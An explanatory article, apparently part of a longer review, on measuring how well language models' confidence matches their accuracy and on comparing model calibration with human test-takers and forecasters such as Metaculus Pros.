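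| Model | Alpaca, without / with | Tulu 3, without / with | OpenHermes, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | .134 / .094 | .096 / .028 | .071 / .014 |
| Llama 3 8B | .113 / .073 | .050 / .012 | .038 / .016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | .343 / .125 | .341 / .020 | .353 / .016 |

Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most. Gemma's ECE fell greatly on two of the collections, but on Alpaca all three models still had an ECE of .07 or more.

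Smoothing helped much less in the versions of Llama 3 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their combination of a large vocabulary and small internal representations, which limits how strongly they can concentrate probability on one token and so leaves little overconfidence for smoothing to correct. Model size alone doesn't predict whether smoothing will work, however. Gemma 2 2B is also small and has an even larger vocabulary, yet it benefited most, which the researchers attribute to a special limit on its logits.

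These tests cover fine-tuning on example replies but not later reinforcement learning, which could undo the benefit. Users of a finished model can't apply label smoothing.

### Presenting the answer as someone else's

Users can reduce calibration error by changing how they ask for a confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models a question with an answer, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and measured P(True). Confidence was on average 16 points higher when the answer was in the model's own turn. Moving it to the user's message lowered the average ECE by 9.8 points, and GPT-5.2's ECE by 7.7 points.

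The researchers call this an ownership bias. The models hadn't necessarily chosen the answers, because the experiment placed each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time. The bias is therefore towards whatever answer the conversation attributes to the model, even one it would never have given.

This remedy doesn't need an answer key or access to the base model, but it requires at least one extra query per question and doesn't change the original answer probabilities. It also leaves a good deal of overconfidence. Only one of the four options is correct, so the confidences for a question should add up to 100%. With the answers in the user's message, they added up to between 135% and 243% on average, depending on how the researchers asked. With the answers in the model's own turn, the totals were between 198% and 315%.

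## Models that reason first or hide their probabilities

Many newer models write out their reasoning, often thousands of tokens, before choosing an option. Researchers can still read the probabilities of A, B, C and D after the reasoning, but these don't measure the same thing as when a model answers immediately. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, outsiders may be unable to read the probabilities and have to use a substitute.

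### The probability of a letter after the reasoning

A language model computes each token's probability from all the text before it, including text it has just written. If its reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", it will almost certainly answer B, even if the reasoning is flawed. The probability of B then measures how clearly that reasoning settled on B, not how likely the model was to reason its way to B.

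Suppose a model works through the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Each run ends with a probability of 99% for one letter, but seven runs end with B and three with C. To find the overall probability of B, the researcher has to average over the reasoning texts the model might write:

P(B | question) = Σ P(r | question) · P(B | question, r)

Here r is one reasoning text, and the ten runs give an estimate of the sum. If the other three letters share the remaining 1% equally in each run, the estimate for B is

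.7 × .99 + .3 × .0033 = .694

and the estimate for C is about .30.

Now suppose an exam has many questions like this one, and that B is right on 70% of them and C on the rest. A researcher who runs the model once per question will record a confidence of .99 and an accuracy of

.7 × .7 + .3 × .3 = .58

which gives an ECE of .41. A researcher who averages ten runs will record a confidence of about .69 in B, which is right 70% of the time. The first would call the model badly overconfident and the second would call it well calibrated.

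A probability of 99% can also be justified, because on simple arithmetic every run may reach the same correct result. One run isn't enough to distinguish that case from the seven-to-three split. The theory that explains base models' calibration doesn't extend to answers that follow long reasoning.

### Letter probabilities in six reasoning models

Müller and colleagues included six reasoning models from four developers in their February 2026 comparison. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral showed the same polarisation as many chat models. Qwen3 and two DeepSeek-R1 models spread their probability over more options and were better calibrated. (The DeepSeek models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1.) The researchers had the impression that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 considered several options and recalled relevant facts, while the other models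 committed to one.

They don't know the cause, but they suspect differences in training, because the results varied by developer and not by size or architecture. With one or two models per developer, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

Measurement problems add to the uncertainty. Magistral almost never finished its reasoning, so the researchers cut it off at 4,096 tokens and inserted a sentence telling it to answer with a single letter. On average, the reasoning models put only 70% of their probability on the four answer letters with the best of four prompts, and 9% with the prompt that worked best for base models. Müller and colleagues suggest that thousands of tokens of reasoning make a model less likely to follow the answer format. Some of the spread in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 might therefore reflect difficulty following the format rather than uncertainty about the answer.

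They also read the letters after only one reasoning text per question, so this test can't show how often another run would have changed the answer.

### Agreement between repeated runs

The most direct remedy is to run the model several times and use the share of runs that reach a given answer as its confidence in that answer. Müller and colleagues drew ten responses to each prompt from 12 post-trained models and found this the best calibrated of the four methods they tried. It worked for gpt-oss-20b, whose letter probabilities had collapsed after a single run. This would be expected if the model is certain within each run but its answers differ between runs, as in the example above.

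In this experiment, the model didn't choose a letter but considered each option separately, wrote out its reasoning and judged the option correct or incorrect. If eight of ten runs reject option A, the confidence in rejecting it is .8. Since three of the four options are wrong, a model that rejected everything would be right 75% of the time. An ECE from this test therefore isn't comparable with one from choosing among four letters.

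The method takes a lot of compute. It runs the model ten times for each of four options, or 40 times per question, and the Qwen3 reasoning model wrote an average of 6,827 tokens per run on GPQA. That comes to about 273,000 tokens per question, compared with one for a direct answer. The researchers had to halve the number of runs for one DeepSeek model on GPQA.

Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often the model would choose an option. If seven of ten agree, a 95% interval for the true share extends from about .35 to .93. This noise makes unanimous answers look overconfident even in a calibrated model. Suppose the model would choose the leading option in 60% of runs on half the questions and in 80% of runs on the other half, and that the leading option is correct at those same rates. When all ten runs agree, the measured confidence is 1, but the answer is right only 79% of the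 time. Using more runs reduces the problem.

More runs don't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. Agreement between runs can also be too low, as it was when Nakkiran and colleagues tested models on school mathematics.

### Asking whether an answer is true

P(True) takes one short extra query per answer and still requires access to token probabilities. It worked well for Anthropic's largest base model in 2022, but in tests by Müller and colleagues, several post-trained models gave almost every answer a P(True) near 1, and the value had no meaningful relation to whether the answer was right. They suggest that the model has already committed to one line of reasoning before it evaluates the answer. If so, P(True) has the same weakness as the letter's probability, because both depend on what the model has just written.

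### Confidence in words and percentages

The cheapest substitute is to ask the model how sure it is, which requires nothing but text. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared this with P(True) on MMLU. Averaged over their six pairs of base and chat models, the ECEs were:

| Method | Base models | Chat models with template |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | .096 | .288 |
| Stated percentage | .393 | .608 |
| Seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" | .340 | .501 |

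The errors are so large partly because the models had to rate all four options in turn, including the three wrong ones. A model that stated 85% for every option would have an ECE of .60. In normal use, a model rates only the option it has chosen, which is right more often. When Shen asked small models for an answer and a percentage together, the ECE ranged from .023 to .687, depending on the model and the exam. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which chat models' stated confidences were better calibrated than their token probabilities, so it isn't settled which method is better.

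The confidence percentages that models state tend to cluster on a few high numbers. Müller and colleagues found no meaningful relation between these numbers and accuracy in any of the chat models. Reasoning models did slightly better, especially gpt-oss on the harder exams.

Temperature scaling can't always correct a stated confidence, c. Here it divides the log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), by a positive number, which can't change their sign. A stated 90% has log-odds of 2.2, so the corrected confidence always stays above 50%. Shen used Platt scaling, which also adds a constant and can therefore move 2.2 to −1.1, or 25%. For Gemma 3 1B, which got 25.5% on ARC-Challenge, the best temperature lowered the ECE from .687 to .262, and Platt scaling lowered it to .030. But the AUROC was .516, so a reader could learn little from the corrected confidences except that the model was usually wrong.

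Shen then used 200 questions with known answers to look for a confidence threshold above which the error rate would stay below 20% with 95% certainty. Shen found such a threshold for three of the 22 combinations of model and exam, and for none when the limit was 10%.

### Whether reasoning helps

The largest comparison, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), covers 80 models on MMLU-Pro. Each model reasoned briefly, answered and stated its confidence as a number. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, rated how much doubt each response expressed through words such as "probably". These ratings had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the stated numbers.

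Their third measure used the token probabilities of the whole response, not just the answer letter. They took the geometric mean, which barely drops when a single token has a low probability. If 99 tokens each have a probability of .99 and the answer letter has .30, the result is still about .98. Multiplying without averaging gives long responses very low scores even when every token is likely, since 500 tokens at .99 give less than .01. Müller and colleagues saw this with a method that multiplies a score for every token, and its results had no meaningful relation to accuracy.

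Tao and colleagues found that reasoning models had a much lower ECE than other models and a slightly higher AUROC. Reasoning also cut the proportion of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%. More accurate models tend to have a lower ECE, but accuracy can't fully explain the difference. GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 did at least as well as GPT-4.1 on these measures when it reasoned first. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) also favours reasoning models, but *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that training small models to reason can make them worse at recognising the limits of their knowledge.

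Studies conflict more sharply on whether chat training improves calibration. Tao and colleagues found that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than the base versions on all three measures. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the base versions of both Qwen3 models they tested had lower ECE for stated percentages. Tao's team had models rate their own answers and discarded responses in the wrong format, while Sanz-Guerrero's team had models rate every option. Either difference could matter, since base models aren't trained to follow instructions about format. Neither result is strong evidence about answer probabilities read directly from the letters.

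### When developers hide the probabilities

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can compute its token probabilities. With a commercial service, the developer decides what to return. Plaut and colleagues could still read letter probabilities for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, but Shen wrote in August 2026 that deployed systems often don't provide them. A model's text is always available, which is one reason recent tests of commercial models tend to use stated percentages.

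Developers could publish the missing calibration figures in their system cards, the reports they release with new models, but they seldom do. Outsiders therefore depend largely on public leaderboards.

### Stated confidence on a very hard exam

The best-known leaderboard with a calibration column is Scale AI's for *Humanity's Last Exam*. Each model gives an answer and its confidence as a percentage, OpenAI's o3-mini marks the answer against the key, and the leaderboard reports an RMS calibration error. Only 24% of the 2,500 questions are multiple choice. The top model gets 54.8% right, with a calibration error of 39 points. The runner-up gets 46.5% right, with an error of 20 points, so its average stated confidence was at most about 67%. The leaderboard lists no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

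These are results for some other models, from tables of *Humanity's Last Exam* scores from February and May 2026. The last column is roughly the error each model would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
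| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

When the exam came out, the models tested typically had errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10%. Much of the improvement since then comes from higher accuracy. GPT-5.4 Pro's error is 11 points lower than GPT-5 Pro's, but as a share of the error in the last column, it fell only from 72% to 68%. For Claude Opus, that share rose slightly from version 4.6 to 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did hardly better than a model that is always certain. The runner-up's error is only 37% of the last column's figure, so high accuracy isn't the only way to get a low error.

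The choice of questions also makes models look overconfident. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a short-answer question qualified only if several leading models answered it incorrectly, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence of 70% and gets 30 wrong. On an exam made up of those 30 questions, it would score zero and look 70 points overconfident. Newer models were not used to select the questions, but they may make some of the same mistakes as the older ones.

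Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because a model that is rightly sure of its answer can be marked wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and that the exam's team partly replicated this finding. The exam's organisers have been correcting questions in a separate version, HLE-Rolling, last updated in September 2026.

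### Why the Gopher result isn't comparable

These tests differ from DeepMind's 2021 test in almost every respect that affects calibration:

| Test | Model | Confidence | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | Base | Letter probability after five solved questions | Choose one of four options | Average confidence and accuracy by subject |
| Letters after reasoning | Post-trained | Letter probability after one reasoning text | Choose one of four options | Accuracy by level of confidence |
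| Agreement | Post-trained | Share of ten runs | Judge each option or solve a problem | Accuracy by level of confidence |
| Scale AI leaderboard | Post-trained | Stated percentage | Mostly short answers | RMS error |

GPT-5.4 Pro's calibration error of 38 points therefore doesn't show that it is worse calibrated than Gopher. That error is based on percentages the chat model wrote, on questions chosen because earlier models failed them. Gopher's chart also has no error score to compare it with.

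To run a comparable test, researchers would give a current base model the same MMLU prompts with five solved questions, read the probabilities of the four answer letters without letting it reason first, and plot the subjects the same way. They can do this for any base model with downloadable weights. For a commercial model, they would need the developer to release the base version or at least its letter probabilities.

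## Comparing models with human forecasters and test-takers

Rae and colleagues compared Gopher's MMLU score with professional forecasters' predictions of how well AI models would do on the exam. This isn't a comparison of calibration, because the forecasters didn't answer any of the exam's questions. Comparing the calibration of people and models requires them to give probabilities for the same questions, whether on an exam or about future events.

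### Predicting a benchmark score

Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MMLU paper, commissioned the forecasts in August 2021 through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For MMLU, their average forecast was 57.1% for 2022 and 63.4% for 2023. Rae and colleagues report 73 forecasters in their main text and 77 in section D.7.

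Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, about a year earlier than the forecasts implied. A straight line between the two forecasts reaches 60.0% in mid-December 2022.

The 57.1% is a predicted score, not a probability. Only the range around it shows how certain the forecaster was. Gopher's calibration figure instead concerns the model's confidence in its own answers. In an equivalent test, Gopher would have forecast the same benchmark scores.

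The forecasters did supply ranges, so Steinhardt could check their calibration. If a 90% interval means what it should, nine in ten results will fall inside. These were the results for June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| CIFAR-10 with deliberately altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |
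| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |

Calibrated forecasters would miss two or more of four such intervals only about 5% of the time if the results were independent. These results weren't independent, because MMLU and MATH both depend on progress in language models, so one surprise could produce both misses. The MATH miss also depended on timing. Google's Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts closed. Had it come a day later, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about MATH instead of far too pessimistic.

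The format may have made the forecasters look more overconfident than they were. Hypermind's website limited how wide some of their ranges could be. One participant, Eli Lifland, gave a 40% chance that a looser limit would have put the MMLU result inside his range. The prize money was also small, about $20 per person per question.

*AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt's 2023 review, reports that the same Hypermind forecasters missed again on MMLU a year later. GPT-4 had raised the record to 86.4% by June 2023, far outside the range they had given the previous summer. Their original forecast for that date was 23 points too low. They did better on MATH, where the result of 69.6% was within their updated range.

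Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in July 2022. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his distribution and the MATH result at the 41st. He ranked the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus about equal to himself. Two results near the middle are reassuring, but a forecaster whose ranges were much too wide would also see results fall near the middle.

Forecasters outside Hypermind also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records across many topics) predicted scores on MMLU, MATH and QuALITY. Both groups guessed too low, and the superforecasters did worse. Later forecasts were closer. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median prediction for FrontierMath, a set of very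 hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median was 20 points too low. Judging the forecasters' calibration would require their full ranges as well as the medians.

### People's confidence in their own answers

In a 1982 chapter, Sarah Lichtenstein, Baruch Fischhoff and Lawrence Phillips reviewed experiments that tested people's calibration on general-knowledge questions. In a typical experiment, people chose between two answers and stated a probability, from 50% to 100%, that their choice was right. Most people were overconfident. In some experiments, about a fifth of the answers that people called certain were wrong.

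The review also describes the hard–easy effect, in which people are most overconfident on hard questions, less so on moderate ones, and often underconfident on easy ones. Their confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than their accuracy. For example, someone whose average confidence falls from 78% to 72% while her accuracy falls from 88% to 60% goes from 10 points underconfident to 12 points overconfident.

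Part of such an effect can come from the way researchers sort the questions. Suppose four people answer 1,000 questions, and each has a 75% chance of getting any given question right and reports 75% confidence. All four are perfectly calibrated. By luck alone, about 260 questions will get two or fewer correct answers. A researcher who labels these "hard" will find 45% accuracy on them and 30 points of overconfidence. On the remaining questions, accuracy will be 86%, and the same people will look 11 points underconfident. Using a different group of people to decide which questions are hard removes this illusion.

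The choice of questions can distort a comparison between people and models. People tested on obscure trivia will look worse calibrated than a model tested on easy science questions, even if both would be equally well calibrated on the same exam. Selecting questions because models failed them, as was done for Humanity's Last Exam, biases the comparison in favour of people.

### The human scores on MMLU

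MMLU's two human scores, 34.5% for crowd workers and an estimated 89.8% for experts, measure only accuracy. The expert estimate relies on results from exam boards, which don't ask candidates how sure they are of their answers. These scores are not enough to calculate a human calibration error on MMLU, so any claim that a model is better calibrated than people on this exam would need new data.

Crowd workers with an accuracy of 34.5% would be calibrated only if their average confidence were also 34.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Judging by the hard–easy effect, most people would probably be more confident than that on professional law or college chemistry. Experts with an accuracy near 90% might instead be underconfident. Human calibration on MMLU would therefore depend heavily on who took the exam.

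### People and models on the same questions

Moore and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They gave their 30 small models the general-knowledge questions that an earlier study had put to older adults, and calculated calibration error for both groups. The human error was .226 or .210, depending on the measure, when the questions had four options, and .445 when the same questions had none. Every model had an error of about .1 or less on at least one measure of uncertainty, and the researchers conclude that the models tended to be better calibrated than the people on most measures.

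The people never stated a confidence, however. The earlier study recorded which options they chose and how long they took. Moore and colleagues used the spread of the group's choices, or the average response time, as a stand-in for uncertainty. The spread is the entropy of the choices, divided by its highest possible value:

uncertainty = −Σ s(i) ln s(i) / ln 4

Here s(i) is the share of people who chose option i. Suppose 70% of people choose the right option and 10% choose each of the other three. The uncertainty is .68, so if confidence is 1 minus uncertainty, the group's confidence is .32, which is 38 points below its accuracy of .70. The result would be the same even if every member had reported 70% confidence and been perfectly calibrated. Response times raise a similar problem, because there is no natural rule for turning six seconds into a probability.

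The researchers also calculated the two errors differently. For the models, they grouped answers into bins of similar confidence, so errors within a bin could cancel. For the people, they took the gap between accuracy and confidence on each question and averaged the gaps. Suppose confidence is .70 on every question, while the group's accuracy is .80 on half the questions and .60 on the rest. The binned error is then zero, while the question-by-question error is .10. Some of the humans' higher error must come from this difference in method, but the published averages aren't enough to determine how much.

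These results are therefore weak evidence that the models were better calibrated, but stronger evidence about whether people and models find the same questions difficult. The models' uncertainty had a weak to moderate correlation with the group's. This correlation was usually lower after post-training and had no consistent relation to model size. A person and a model can be equally well calibrated but unsure about different questions, in which case each would be useful for checking the other.

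Two of the 421 questions had to be removed because a well-informed model's correct answers would have been marked wrong. One asked who held a political office, and the answer had changed since the people were tested. The other asked about a detail of *The Little Prince*, and the official answer was wrong.

### Skilled forecasters

People and models can forecast the same questions before anyone knows the answers. On a reliability diagram for yes-or-no forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's points follow the diagonal from 0 to 1, whereas confidence in the top answer on a four-option exam can't fall below .25.

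Groups of forecasters can be well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, over periods from hours to years, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. With so many questions, almost none of the measured error is due to chance.

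Averaging the forecasts of well-calibrated people can produce a poorly calibrated group forecast. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that raises the probability of an event to 70%. Each is calibrated alone. Together, the two pieces of evidence justify about 84%, but the average forecast is still 70%, so the team is underconfident. If both had read the same article, 70% would be right. Averaging is therefore more likely to make a team underconfident if its members are people with varied knowledge than if they are AI systems that rely on similar models and news searches.

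### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus runs a regular contest between AI forecasting systems, called bots, and ten professional forecasters, called Pros. It published the full design and results of the spring 2026 contest, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The Pros answered 99 of the questions. The organisers hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. They selected the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. They then combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median, and compared the two teams.

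The scores are based on logarithms. On a yes-or-no question, the difference between two forecasters is

100 × ln(p / q)

where p and q are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the Pros in each season:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
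| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result, published on 1 December 2026, has a p-value of .935, which implies a 95% interval of about 6 points on either side of −0.26. Either team could therefore have had a modest advantage that was not detected. The improvement since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance. Four of the ten Pros still finished individually ahead of every bot, down from nine in the spring.

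*ForecastBench*, a separate benchmark, supports the same conclusion. In October 2025, superforecasters had a Brier score of .081 on it and GPT-4.5 had .101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in 2026 that the gap had probably closed. *Not So Fast*, from the forecasting company Good Judgment, disputes the choice of questions. It argues that some questions meant to be about real-world events, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be settled with a sports database. *ForecastBench* also takes questions from public forecasting sites, so a system that can look up the crowd's current forecasts there could appear well calibrated by copying them.

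### A tie on score is not a tie on calibration

A forecasting score depends on both calibration and information, as the Brier score does on exams. For example, two forecasters who each pick an outcome for every yes-or-no question will both have a log loss of .611 if one always has 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, while the other always has 90% confidence and is right 77% of the time. The second forecaster knows more but loses that advantage through overconfidence. Lowering that forecaster's confidence from 90% to 77% would gain about 7 points per question on the Metaculus scale, more than the gap between the teams in either 2026 season.

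Calibration errors in opposite directions can also produce a tie. Suppose the Pros give 98% to each of a series of events, the bots give 90%, and 95% of the events happen. The Pros are then 3 percentage points overconfident, and the bots are 5 percentage points underconfident. The Pros gain 8.5 points on the bots when an event happens and lose 161 when it doesn't. The average difference is almost zero, although the Pros win on 95% of the questions.

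Scores in the spring contest followed a similar pattern. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the averages were nearly equal. Perhaps the Pros were sometimes overconfident, the bots had better information on a few questions, or the Pros were just unlucky. Metaculus found that the bot team trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones, but led by 3.47 on numerical ones. Only nine questions were multiple-choice, so the difference on those means little.

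A single season has too few questions to show which team is better calibrated. The spring contest compared the two teams on 63 yes-or-no questions. If a perfectly calibrated team's forecasts were spread evenly over five bins, mostly near 20% or 80%, chance alone would give it an ECE of about .09. Real differences in calibration between skilled teams are probably smaller than that. Pooling seasons would help, but the bots change between seasons, so the pooled figure wouldn't describe any particular system.

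### From exams to forecasts

A model that is well calibrated on exams is not necessarily well calibrated when forecasting. The answer to an exam question was settled before the model was trained, and often appears in books and web pages it was trained on, so its confidence only has to reflect what it knows. A forecast also has to reflect how unpredictable the world is. A test-taker who knew every answer could assign each a probability of 1 and be calibrated, but no amount of knowledge would justify that certainty about an election two years away.

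The answer options also differ. An exam question has four options and exactly one right answer, and the right answers are spread fairly evenly across the letters, whereas "yes" and "no" are seldom equally common in forecasting. If only 15% of the proposed events happen, a forecaster who treats the two options as equally likely will be 35 percentage points too high on average before considering any evidence. The prompt that Metaculus gives its own bots tells the model that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. If a bot's forecasts are well calibrated, that advice might contribute as much as the model does.

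Training also helps less with forecasts. The main explanation for base models' calibration applies to text like the training data, but the training data can't contain the event being forecast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes forecasting as a valuable test because a model can't have memorised the answers. It also notes that models from 2023 often did about as well as chance and were often overconfident. Also in 2023, OpenAI reported an ECE of .007 on MMLU for the base version of GPT-4. The forecasting studies didn't use that base model with lettered options, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither can be safely inferred from the other.

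Finally, Gopher's probabilities were the ones it assigned to answer letters, whereas the Metaculus bots read a news summary, write out their reasoning and then state a percentage. A bot's good forecasts are therefore no evidence about the calibration of its letter probabilities, and vice versa.

Some general skill might still carry over between exams and forecasting, such as a habit of lowering confidence when evidence is thin. Researchers could test this by giving the same models an exam and a set of forecasting questions, asking for probabilities in the same way in both, and checking whether the models that are better calibrated on one are also better calibrated on the other. Even within forecasting, it is unclear how far skill carries over from one type of question to another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters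 on traditional questions. He wants researchers to find out how far this success extends to other types, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test would give people and models the same questions, chosen before anyone has seen how either group does on them. On an exam, experts should check the answer key and remove questions whose answers change over time. In a forecasting contest, people and models need the same background material, the same deadline and the same access to other people's forecasts. Every event should occur after the models' training data ends, and the questions should open to both groups at the same time.

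People and models should both give a probability for every option. Researchers can also record the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, but people have no equivalent, so the main comparison has to use stated probabilities. Both groups should know the scoring rule, which should be proper. The same rule should apply when a person declines to answer and when a model replies in the wrong format. Response times and the spread of a group's answers cannot replace a probability that a person states.

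A study that compares models with people should say who the people were. Gopher's score of 60.0% on MMLU is well above that of crowd workers and well below that of experts, and the choice of group could affect a calibration comparison just as much. Individuals should be compared with single models, and teams of people with teams of models whose forecasts are combined by the same method. If each person has answered enough questions, a separate reliability diagram for each keeps one person's overconfidence from cancelling out another's underconfidence.

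The number of questions matters more than the number of models. If typical confidence is near 75% and the models' errors are unrelated to the humans' errors, a 5-point difference in average overconfidence is twice its standard error with 600 questions. Detecting such a difference with 80% probability would take nearly 1,200 questions. One person would need about 20 hours to answer them at a minute each, so a study would have to divide the questions among many people and give every model the full set. A paired bootstrap over the questions would give an interval for the difference in calibration.
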